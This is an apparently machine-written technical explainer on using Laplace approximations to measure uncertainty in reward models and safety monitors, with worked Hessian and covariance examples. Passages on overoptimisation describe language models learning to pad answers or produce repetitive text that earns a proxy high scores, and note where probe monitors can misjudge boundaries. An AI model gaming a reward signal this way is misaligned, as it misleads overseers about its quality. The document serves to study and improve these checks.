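# Laplace approximations for reward models and monitors, and the solutions they miss

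## What does it mean to be uncertain about a trained reward model?

The Laplace approximation estimates how precisely a set of data determines the parameters of a statistical model. It places a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the parameter values that training produced, and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss at that point. The more steeply the loss rises around the point, the narrower the Gaussian, which means the data are compatible with a smaller range of values. Researchers have used the method on neural networks since the early 1990s. More recently they have applied it to reward models and monitors, the networks that developers use to steer and check language models.

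### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), which stands for how good people would judge the response to be. People find it hard to give such numbers consistently, so developers collect comparisons instead: an annotator, human or AI, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the picks to the scores. In words, the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. In symbols,

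P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

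A monitor is a classifier that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags unwanted behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Each is a small network, or "probe", trained on the language model's activations for prompts labelled harmful or harmless. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. The loss is again logistic, but it is applied to single prompts instead of the pairs a reward model needs, so most of what follows holds for both monitors and reward models.

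### Why the fitted score is a risky target

Developers try to maximise a reward model's score. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it tends to write high-scoring responses. Both procedures search for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model's score is too high.

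In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As they optimised harder against a proxy, its score kept climbing while the gold score rose and later fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an overoptimised model, asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, produced a string of repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy scored this response 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. Overoptimisation differs from overfitting in that an overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimised model does get better at earning the proxy's score, but that score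 no longer matches what people wanted.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, with equal variance in each. Then a response that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better, because selecting for a high score selects equally for quality and noise. Gao and colleagues call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. High-scoring responses are worse than their scores suggest, but expected quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among the responses that optimisation favours. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one such mechanism, extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation leaves the range where the proxy and the goal went together. Some errors do no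 harm. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy is off by the same constant on every response. It still ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it does no damage, however large n is.

A reward model's average accuracy doesn't show how well the training data support its score for each response, which a developer would like to know. More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Here M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the optimised model's responses may drift from the original model's, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M, which raises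 the achievable gain by only about 40%.

### Prior, posterior and the shape of the loss

Bayesian statistics replaces the single fitted θ with a probability distribution over all possible θ. It begins with a prior, which expresses what values seem plausible before any data arrive. For neural networks the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision α, the inverse of its variance, so a large α favours small weights. The likelihood is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the recorded data D; for a reward model it is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the picks. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior:

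p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

The negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, the ordinary training loss summed over the comparisons plus (α/2)‖θ‖², a penalty on large weights. Minimising this penalised loss therefore maximises the posterior. The point where training stops, θ̂, is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

A reward model with one parameter, θ, might have a posterior curve with a tall hump at θ = 1, a lower hump at θ = 4 and almost nothing in between. The top of each hump is a mode. The area under a hump is its probability, so a low, broad hump can hold more probability than a tall, thin one. If the hump at θ = 4 holds less probability than the hump at θ = 1, then θ = 4 is a minor mode.

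Taking the negative logarithm turns the humps into valleys. Gradient descent that starts at 0 moves down to 1 and stays there, while a start at 5 leads to 4. A valley's basin is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches its floor. At the floor, the slope is zero and the second derivative measures how sharply the valley curves upwards. The sharper the curve, the narrower the corresponding hump. With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H, and the Laplace approximation uses its inverse as the covariance of the Gaussian.

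This picture makes two simplifications that matter later. First, it treats θ̂ as the MAP estimate, which is the highest point of the whole posterior, but training only finds the lowest loss in the basin where it started. Second, θ̂ may not reach even that minimum, because developers commonly run through the preference data just once to avoid overfitting.

### Noisy labels and doubtful models

A forecast that each of two responses has a 50% chance of being preferred can have different causes. Annotators may disagree about which response is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that annotators judge responses under instructions and time pressure, that reasonable annotators can disagree, and that some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The Bradley–Terry model handles disagreement by treating each label as the toss of a weighted coin, and more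 data will not remove this randomness, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. The 50% may also come from not knowing which reward model is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the right comparisons would reduce it.

An identity in *RewardUQ* (2026), a study that compares methods of measuring uncertainty in reward models, separates the two. Let Y be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

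Var[Y] = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The first term measures how much the forecasts of plausible models differ, and the second measures the noise in the label that remains within each model. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one gives the first response a 90% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 10%. The average forecast is 50% and the variance of the label is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the disagreement between the models and 0.09 from noise. If both models give 50%, the average forecast and the total variance are the same, but all of the variance is noise. A developer who sees only the average forecast cannot distinguish the two cases, although collecting better comparisons would help only in the first.

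*RewardUQ* also concludes from the Bradley–Terry assumption that any remaining uncertainty about the reward is uncertainty about the model, since the coin toss accounts for all the noise in the labels. (Some researchers instead assume that the reward varies at random, which divides the uncertainty differently.) An ordinary reward model returns one number per response, and that number carries no measure of uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. A monitor's score has the same limitation. Kramár and colleagues pass prompts with middling probe scores to a larger model for a second look, which works well in their tests. But a middling score only means that a prompt is near the boundary drawn by that particular probe. Another probe that did equally well on the training data might draw the boundary elsewhere.

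### Correct or long?

If annotators always preferred the correct response, and the correct response was always the longer one, then a reward model that scores correctness and one that scores length fit the training comparisons equally well, as does any blend of the two. The two models disagree only when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. A language model trained against the length-scoring model will learn to pad its answers.

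If the longer answer is always the correct one, more comparisons of the same sort can't show whether a reward model rewards length or correctness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one at any sample size. Telling length and correctness apart requires comparisons in which the longer answer is not the correct one. Without them, training still returns one of the reward functions that fit the data, and which one may depend only on the random starting weights. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines as a model having many distinct ways to reach equivalent performance on held-out data of the same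 kind.

Length matters in practice. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 and 0.37 for two recent reward models. These correlations do not prove that the models reward length itself, since longer answers may often be better. Reward models may also reward features other than correctness and length. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, the language model's responses became shorter as intended, but also more confidently worded and less accurate on open-ended questions.

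Retraining provides more direct evidence that real preference data leave such choices open. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on data like their training data and found that they diverged on other kinds of data. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues report high variance between probes that differ only in their random initialisation, enough to make it worth training many and keeping the best.

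### What "another solution" can mean

The phrase "another solution" covers several relations between θ̂ and some other setting of the parameters.

The other setting may be close to θ̂. For example, the last layer of a reward model might add up a correctness feature and a length feature, each with its own weight. Moving a little weight from correctness to length leaves every training comparison as well fitted as before, because the two features always rose together in the training data. But it changes the scores of short correct answers and long wrong ones. Here the alternative is in the same basin as θ̂, and the training loss is flat between them.

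The other setting may instead compute a different function and lie in a separate basin. One training run may learn features that track correctness and barely respond to length, while another does the reverse. A network with weights halfway between the two may compute neither feature properly and fit the data badly, in which case a ridge of high loss separates the two solutions. They correspond to the valleys at 1 and 4 in the one-parameter picture.

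Two reward models can also have different parameters and still give every response the same score. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the scores. A layer of ten interchangeable units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves every output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these parameter symmetries. The strict definition, which is the one that matters here, requires the output to stay the same on every possible input. The survey also discusses looser definitions that only require the loss to stay the same, perhaps on a limited set of data. Under a loose enough definition, exchanging a model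 that rewards "correct" for one that rewards "long" would count as a symmetry, and we would lose the most important distinction in the subject, between models that reward different things and models that differ only in their parameters.

For safety, another parameter setting, whether nearby or in a separate basin, counts as an alternative only if it scores some new responses differently. Two settings that compute the same function make the same errors on the same responses, however far apart they are. The number of modes is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) observes that multiple modes in the parameters need not produce multiple modes in the predictions, and shows experimentally that they sometimes do.

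The Laplace approximation uses only θ̂ and the curvature there, so it does not measure this variety directly. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) calls it simple and fast but notes that it captures a single mode and ignores the rest. A developer who worries that a reward model has learned "long" wants to know about the solutions that training did not return. It matters, then, whether a Gaussian built from the curvature at one solution can reveal alternatives that optimisation missed, in the same basin or in another, and how much of its width comes from parameter changes that leave the learned function the same.

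## How does the curvature of the loss become a covariance?

The Laplace approximation relies on two facts: almost any smooth loss looks like a parabola close to a minimum, and the exponential of an upside-down parabola is a Gaussian. The idea goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) credits David MacKay with bringing it to neural networks in 1992.

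### From a parabola to a Gaussian

Write L(θ) for the negative log posterior, which is the training loss summed over the comparisons plus the penalty (α/2)‖θ‖². A second-order Taylor expansion around θ̂ gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂),

where g is the gradient of L at θ̂ and H is the Hessian there. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the term with g vanishes. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), and therefore

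p(θ | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)).

A Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ has a density proportional to exp(−½(θ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − μ)). Matching the two expressions gives μ = θ̂ and Σ = H⁻¹. With a single parameter, the variance is one over the second derivative, so a second derivative of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2.

A developer can compute the second derivatives of the loss at θ̂ after training and invert the resulting matrix, without changing the training itself. But the shape of the posterior further from θ̂ is then extrapolated from the curvature at that point. *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, explains that this extrapolation is safe when the dataset is large and the model has a fixed number of parameters that the data can identify, because the posterior is then so narrow that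 the parabola only has to be accurate near θ̂. Large reward models usually have far more parameters than comparisons, so this argument does not cover them.

Signs are easy to get wrong because some authors expand the loss and others the log posterior, whose Hessian at the peak is −H. In their paper on reward models, Yang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of a Hessian that is already negative, so the printed log posterior rises away from its peak. They also add the prior precision to the second derivative of the log likelihood when they should subtract it. For a single parameter whose log likelihood has second derivative −21, with prior precision α = 1, the variance should be 1/(21 + 1) = 1/22. The printed formula gives 1/20, as if the prior had made the parameter less certain, and with no data it gives a variance of −1. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang,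 Robeyns and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, has both errors in its main text, but the signs are right in its appendix, which sets out the formulas for computation. The signs are also right in the expansion in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

### The Hessian of a Bradley–Terry loss

For comparison i, let dᵢ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let pᵢ = σ(dᵢ) be the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is −log pᵢ. Its slope with respect to dᵢ is −(1 − pᵢ), and its second derivative is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The difference dᵢ depends in turn on θ. Write vᵢ for its gradient, which is the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the gradient of the rejected one's. The chain rule then gives

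H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢvᵢᵀ − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)∇²dᵢ + αI.

The matrix vᵢvᵢᵀ, the outer product of vᵢ with itself, adds curvature along vᵢ and none at right angles to it. A comparison therefore narrows the Gaussian only along the combination of parameters that moves the two scores apart. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the model gives even odds and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives the same factor for a method that updates the parameters after every comparison, and notes that a pair barely changes them when the model confidently predicts the choice. If a network fits its training data so closely that it gives 99.9% to every recorded choice, each comparison adds 1/250 of the curvature it would add at even odds, so the Gaussian lies closer to the prior.

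If the reward is a linear function of θ, the second derivatives ∇²dᵢ are zero and the Hessian is exactly

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢvᵢᵀ + αI.

This is the case for the linear head in *RewardUQ*, where a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a fixed feature vector z and the reward is θᵀz. The gradient difference vᵢ is then the difference between two feature vectors.

For a deep network, ∇²dᵢ takes a lot of computation, and with ReLU units it does not exist everywhere. It can also make H negative in some direction, which would mean a negative variance. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) leaves out the term containing ∇²dᵢ and keeps Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)vᵢvᵢᵀ, which needs only first derivatives and is never negative in any direction. So for a deep network the short formula above still defines H, but as an approximation. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference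 for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) shows that leaving the term out amounts to replacing the network with its tangent at θ̂, which is a model that is linear in the parameters.

The GGN omits a term that weights each ∇²dᵢ, which measures the curvature of the network, by 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If annotators chose with the probabilities the model forecasts, these contributions would cancel on average, because a fraction p of them would have weight 1 − p, and a fraction 1 − p would have weight p and the opposite sign. For this kind of loss, the GGN therefore equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages over labels drawn from the model. The omission matters less when the model's forecasts are well calibrated.

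### From uncertain parameters to uncertain scores

A covariance over millions of weights is of little use by itself. To get from the weights to a reward, the usual method is again a first-order expansion:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + jᵀ(θ − θ̂),

where j is the gradient of this response's score with respect to the parameters, taken at θ̂. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the reward has mean r_θ̂(x, y), the score that the ordinary reward model returns, and variance

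Var[r] = jᵀΣj.

This is linearised Laplace. Sampled Laplace instead draws parameters from the Gaussian and runs the real network on each draw. Daxberger and colleagues note that sampled Laplace can perform poorly with the GGN, which gives the covariance for the tangent model.

A comparison between two responses, with gradients j and j′, depends on the difference between their scores. Its variance is

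Var[r − r′] = (j − j′)ᵀΣ(j − j′) = Var[r] + Var[r′] − 2 Cov[r, r′].

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on choosing a language model by pairwise comparison, has the same three terms in its formula for the probability that one option beats another. The covariance matters because two responses to the same prompt usually share much of what makes their scores uncertain. Suppose the reward includes a constant b added to every score. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so no comparison can determine it. It therefore keeps its full prior variance of 1/α, which increases the variance of each reward but not of the difference between them. *RewardUQ* gives each reward its own interval and bounds a preference by comparing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. This ignores the covariance and can make a well-determined preference look uncertain.

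Averaging the logistic function σ over the Gaussian turns an uncertain reward difference into a probability. If the Gaussian has mean m and variance s², a standard approximation to this average is σ(m/√(1 + πs²/8)). Uncertainty moves the probability towards 50% but never changes which response the model rates higher.

### One hundred comparisons, two features

The two-feature reward model from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its reward is θ₁ × correct + θ₂ × long, and we set α = 1. In each of 100 comparisons, one response is one unit higher on both features, so the feature difference is always (1, 1). The annotators choose that response 89 times.

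Only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ affects the fit. Without a prior, the sum would settle at log(89/11) ≈ 2.09, where the forecast is exactly 89%. The prior pulls it down to 1.99 and, since it favours small weights, splits it evenly. The estimate is therefore very close to (1, 1). At this point the model forecasts 88%, so p(1 − p) ≈ 0.106, and

H ≈ 10.6 × [1 1; 1 1] + [1 0; 0 1].

The curvature is about 22 in the direction (1, 1), where both weights rise together, and exactly 1 in the direction (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. These are the eigenvalues of H. The curvature in the direction (1, −1) comes entirely from the prior, because the comparisons contribute none.

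In one new pair, the first response is again more correct and longer. The difference in score is 1.99, with variance 2/22.1 and standard deviation 0.30, so forecasts within one standard deviation run from 84% to 91%. In another new pair, the first response is more correct but shorter, a difference of (1, −1). The two weights cancel, so the difference in score is zero. Its variance is 2/1 and its standard deviation is 1.41, so the same range runs from 20% to 80%. An ordinary reward model would give only the tie, while the Gaussian also shows that the tie comes from a lack of relevant data. Ten comparisons of short correct answers with long wrong ones would cut the standard deviation from 1.41 to about 0.6, whereas ten more of the old kind would leave it unchanged.

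The example also shows why the variances of individual rewards can mislead about how certain a comparison is. Two long responses with features (0, 3) and (1, 4) have rewards with standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.3, because the weight on length is uncertain. But their features differ by (1, 1), as in the training pairs, so the standard deviation of the difference in reward is only 0.30.

The Gaussian works here because the reward is linear. Every comparison adds zero or positive curvature at every θ, and the prior adds α, so the loss is convex with a single minimum, and the posterior has one peak. The other solutions lie around that same minimum. A model that rewards only length sits at about (0, 2) and one that rewards only correctness at about (2, 0), each a step of (1, −1) or its opposite from the estimate. Either step raises L by exactly 1, so both models have 37% of the maximum posterior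 density. The Gaussian is exact along this line because only the quadratic penalty changes. It is less accurate along (1, 1), where it predicts that a step of the same length raises the loss by 22 in both directions, while the true rise is 14 towards larger weights and 34 towards smaller ones. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, a neural network's posterior will have many peaks. A Gaussian fitted at one of them may not cover the other solutions.

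### What the economies discard

The full covariance soon becomes impossible to store as the number of parameters grows. A linear head on 4,096 features needs a matrix of 17 million entries, which is easy to store. Yang and colleagues train about 6 million LoRA weights on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the full Hessian for those weights would have 36 trillion entries and take up more than 140 terabytes. All practical methods therefore simplify the matrix, and the two-feature example shows how much the result can depend on which simplification is used.

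The simplification that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal of H, which treats all weights as independent. In the example, both diagonal entries are 11.6, so the approximate covariance gives a standard deviation of 0.42 both to the pair that differs by (1, 1) and to the pair that differs by (1, −1). This hides the confound, which consisted entirely of the correlation between the two weights. MacKay advised against the diagonal version in 1992. Daxberger and colleagues mention later work that finds it usable in sufficiently deep networks, but in their own tests on image classifiers it did significantly worse than the Kronecker-factored version. Yang and colleagues found no consistent gain from it in language models.

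Kronecker factors keep the correlations within a layer. For a single input, the gradient with respect to a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the signal a entering the layer and the gradient g at its output. The layer's curvature is an average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The approximation averages each factor separately, giving E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing the two factors takes 34 million numbers instead of the 280 trillion in the full matrix. The approximation discards all correlation between layers and any tendency of large signals to coincide with large gradients. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses these factors for a language model at a fixed checkpoint.

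A common shortcut for including the prior adds √α to each factor instead of α to their product, which can make the variance far too small. For example, suppose α = 1 and, in some direction, the input factor has eigenvalue 100 and the output factor has eigenvalue 0. The data contribute no curvature in that direction, so the precision should be 1. The shortcut gives (100 + 1)(0 + 1) = 101, so the variance is about a hundred times too small. Daxberger and colleagues call the shortcut potentially crude and describe how to avoid it by decomposing the factors into eigenvectors and adding α exactly.

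Another option is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The reward is linear in those weights, so the GGN equals the true Hessian and linearised prediction is exact. Daxberger and colleagues make this the default in their software. However, this approach ignores all uncertainty about the features. Suppose the lower layers had learned to pass on only length. The same 100 comparisons would then give the length weight a value of 1.91 with a standard deviation of 0.29, and the model would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one with great confidence.

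*RewardUQ* takes a different shortcut with its linear head: it leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because they change whenever θ does and the sum would need recomputing after every new batch of labels. Since the factors are never above a quarter, each comparison then gets at least four times the weight it should. The table lists the standard deviations each version gives in the two-feature example.

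| Version of the covariance | Pair differing by (1, 1) | Pair differing by (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| Diagonal only | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Factors p(1 − p) left out | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Last layer, features carry only length | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For language models, the most influential compromise has been Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA. LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. The Gaussian covers only the entries of A and B, so it leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights. Yang and colleagues treat A and B as two separate layers with Kronecker factors, which drops the correlation between them. One factor of each pair is tiny, but the other is about as large as the original weight matrix, so they keep only its leading directions. They treat the curvature in the remaining directions as zero, which leaves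 the variance there at its prior value. This truncation tends to overstate uncertainty, while the √α shortcut tends to understate it. The extra memory is 1–5% of what fine-tuning takes. Prediction adds more overhead because each new input needs a backward pass through the model to obtain j, as *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model's confidence on a small set of common-sense questions differed from its accuracy by 31 percentage points on average. A Gaussian over the output layer's LoRA weights reduced this gap to 23 points, and one over all the LoRA weights reduced it to 2. That result shows that the overall width is about right on questions like the training ones, but not that the covariance has the right shape. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) finds that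 temperature scaling is often competitive on such tests, even though it only divides every score by the same constant and so cannot distinguish a pair that differs by (1, 1) from one that differs by (1, −1).

### Where the prior sets the width

Along an eigenvector of the data's curvature with eigenvalue λ, the variance is 1/(λ + α). The prior hardly matters when λ is much larger than α, but when λ is zero the variance stays at its prior value, 1/α. Yang and colleagues compute the covariance in a form that shows this directly. They start from the prior variance 1/α in every direction and subtract a correction for what the data determine.

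In the two-feature example, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 with θ̂ fixed raises the standard deviation from 0.301 to 0.307 for the (1, 1) pair and from 1.41 to 4.47 for the (1, −1) pair. The Gaussian correctly identifies which pair is uncertain, but the developer's choice of α determines how uncertain it is. *FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) argues that a Gaussian prior with equal variance on all weights, commonly considered uninformative, encodes definite and partly wrong beliefs, such as that the weights are independent. It also argues that nobody can say what a sensible prior on an individual weight would be.

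Developers usually choose α after training, in one of two ways. They can try several values and keep the one that gives the best forecasts on held-out data. Or they can maximise the evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, which the Laplace approximation supplies in closed form:

log evidence ≈ log p(D | θ̂) − (α/2)‖θ̂‖² + ½ Σₖ log(α/(λₖ + α)).

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of the data's curvature. The middle term penalises a prior too narrow to accommodate θ̂, and the last term penalises one much wider than the data require. In the example, with θ̂ fixed, the evidence peaks near α = 0.5. Using that value would widen the (1, −1) pair's standard deviation from 1.41 to 2.0.

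Neither way of choosing α tests the width where it matters most, in the directions that the data do not constrain. A direction with λₖ = 0 contributes log 1 = 0 to the sum, so the evidence sets α from the size of the fitted weights and the directions that the data do constrain, and the same α is then applied everywhere else. Held-out comparisons have the same limitation if they resemble the training set. When the longer answer is always the correct one there too, they contain no (1, −1) pairs that could reveal a bad α. Daxberger and colleagues report that tuning on ordinary validation data tends to leave the approximation overconfident about outliers. One published remedy adds a bonus for uncertain forecasts on a chosen set of unusual inputs, so the width then depends partly on which inputs are chosen.

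The α in the covariance should also match the one used in training, but often it does not. *RewardUQ* writes its training loss as an average over n comparisons plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², but its Hessian as a sum over comparisons plus λI. Multiplying the training loss by n turns the average into a sum and the penalty into (nλ/2)‖θ‖², so the matching prior precision is nλ. The main training set has about 62,000 comparisons, so using λ instead makes the variance about 62,000 times too large in every direction that the data do not constrain.

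Yang and colleagues fine-tune with no weight penalty and add the prior only afterwards. Training therefore stops at a point that is not a MAP estimate, and the gradient of L there is not zero. In the two-feature example, every gradient of the unpenalised loss points along (1, 1), so training never changes the difference θ₁ − θ₂. If the weights start at (0.5, −0.5), they end near (1.5, 0.5), and the model prefers the short correct answer by one point. If they start at (−0.5, 0.5), it prefers the long wrong answer by one point. A Gaussian with α = 1 around either result gives that preference a standard deviation of 1.41, which is wide enough to include the opposite preference, but its centre still depends on the arbitrary starting weights.

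## Can a quasi-Newton optimiser supply the covariance?

The calculations so far compute the curvature at θ̂ from scratch after training, but some optimisers estimate curvature during training. Newton's method moves from θ to θ − H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and H⁻¹ is the same inverse Hessian that the Laplace approximation uses as a covariance. Quasi-Newton methods replace H⁻¹ with an estimate, B, and refine it at every step using gradients they compute anyway. (This B is unrelated to the LoRA matrix of the same name.) If the final B were accurate, a developer could use it as the covariance without further computation.

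### Curvature from successive gradients

The best-known quasi-Newton method is BFGS, which takes its name from Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. Each step moves the parameters by s = θ_new − θ_old and changes the gradient by y = g_new − g_old. With one parameter, y/s estimates the second derivative, so s/y estimates the variance. With many parameters and a quadratic loss, y = Hs, and therefore H⁻¹y = s. BFGS changes B so that it satisfies the same equation:

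B_new = (I − syᵀ/yᵀs) B (I − ysᵀ/yᵀs) + ssᵀ/yᵀs.

Multiplying both sides by y confirms this, because the right-hand bracket maps y to zero and the last term maps it to s. Many symmetric matrices satisfy the equation, and BFGS picks the one closest to the old B under a suitable measure of distance. Each step therefore supplies the curvature in only one direction.

The update requires yᵀs > 0, which means the slope along the step has increased. When this condition holds, if B gives a positive variance in every direction, so does the new B. Optimisers normally choose the length of each step to satisfy the condition, and they skip the update when it fails.

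B is too large to store for a large model. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, stores only the last few pairs of s and y, usually five to ten, and uses them to multiply any vector v by B. It works from the newest pair to the oldest, each time computing a = sᵀv/yᵀs and replacing v with v − ay. It then multiplies the result by the initial matrix and works back from the oldest pair to the newest, each time computing b = yᵀv/yᵀs and adding (a − b)s. The optimiser applies this procedure to the gradient to get the direction of its next step. Applying it to j, the gradient of a response's score, gives Bj and hence the variance jᵀBj. Ten pairs for the 6 million LoRA weights in Yang and colleagues' experiments contain 120 million numbers, compared with 36 trillion for the full Hessian.

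### A valley with two curvatures

Estima's *BFGS Algorithm*, a page from the manual of the statistics package RATS, describes when B is exact. If the loss is quadratic with K parameters, K steps recover the Hessian completely, provided each step goes to the lowest point along its direction. According to the manual, the standard errors will be wrong if there are fewer steps than parameters.

A loss with two parameters shows how wrong they can be. Let L = ½(100a² + 0.01b²), so the true variances are 0.01 for a and 100 for b. Start at (1, 1) with B = I, the usual default. The gradient is (100, 0.01), which points almost entirely along a. The lowest point in that direction is close to a = 0, b = 0.9999. The step is s ≈ (−1, −0.0001), the gradient changes by y ≈ (−100, −0.000001), and the update gives

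B ≈ [0.01 0.000001; 0.000001 1].

The loss has fallen from 50 to 0.005 and the gradient from 100 to about 0.01, so a loose stopping rule ends the run here. That is reasonable for the fit, because b is one unit from its best value, a tenth of its true standard deviation. But B gives b a variance of 1 when the true variance is 100, and the 1 comes from the initial matrix.

The estimate is generally worst where the uncertainty is largest, because low curvature produces a small gradient. The optimiser hardly moves in that direction and gains almost no information about the curvature there, so the initial B acts as an unstated prior. Many versions of L-BFGS also rescale the initial matrix to (yᵀs/yᵀy)I. Here the last step ran along the steep direction, so the rescaled matrix is 0.01 × I and the variance of b is ten thousand times too small. The table shows how the result after one step depends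 on the starting point and the initial matrix.

| Start | Initial matrix | Variance of a | Variance of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | I | 0.01 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Rescaled, 0.01 × I | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 100 × I | 0.01 | 100 |
| (0, 1) | I | 1 | 100 |
| True values | | 0.01 | 100 |

The same thing happens in the example of correctness and length. If training starts with both weights at zero, every gradient points along (1, 1), so B never changes along (1, −1). With B = I at the start, the standard deviation for a short correct answer against a long wrong one is 1.41 whatever α the developer chose. That is right for α = 1, but for α = 0.1 it should be 4.47. Starting with B = I/α, the prior covariance, would fix this, because unexplored directions would keep their prior variance. If the data constrain an unexplored direction, this choice makes the Gaussian too wide there, which is usually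 the safer error.

### Good steps from a poor covariance

More steps reduce the problem but may not remove it. According to *Block BFGS Methods* (2016), the BFGS estimate of the Hessian need not converge to the true Hessian even when the optimiser reaches the solution. *Approximating Higher-Order Derivative Tensors Using Secant Updates* (2023) explains why, citing a result by Dennis and Moré that fast convergence only requires the estimate to become accurate along the directions in which the optimiser steps. A fast, successful run is therefore no evidence that B is a good covariance.

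B also depends on the optimiser's path, whereas the exact Laplace covariance depends only on the point where training ends. In the two-curvature example, runs that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) both reach the same minimum in one step, but the first gives variances of 0.01 and 1, and the second gives variances of 1 and 100.

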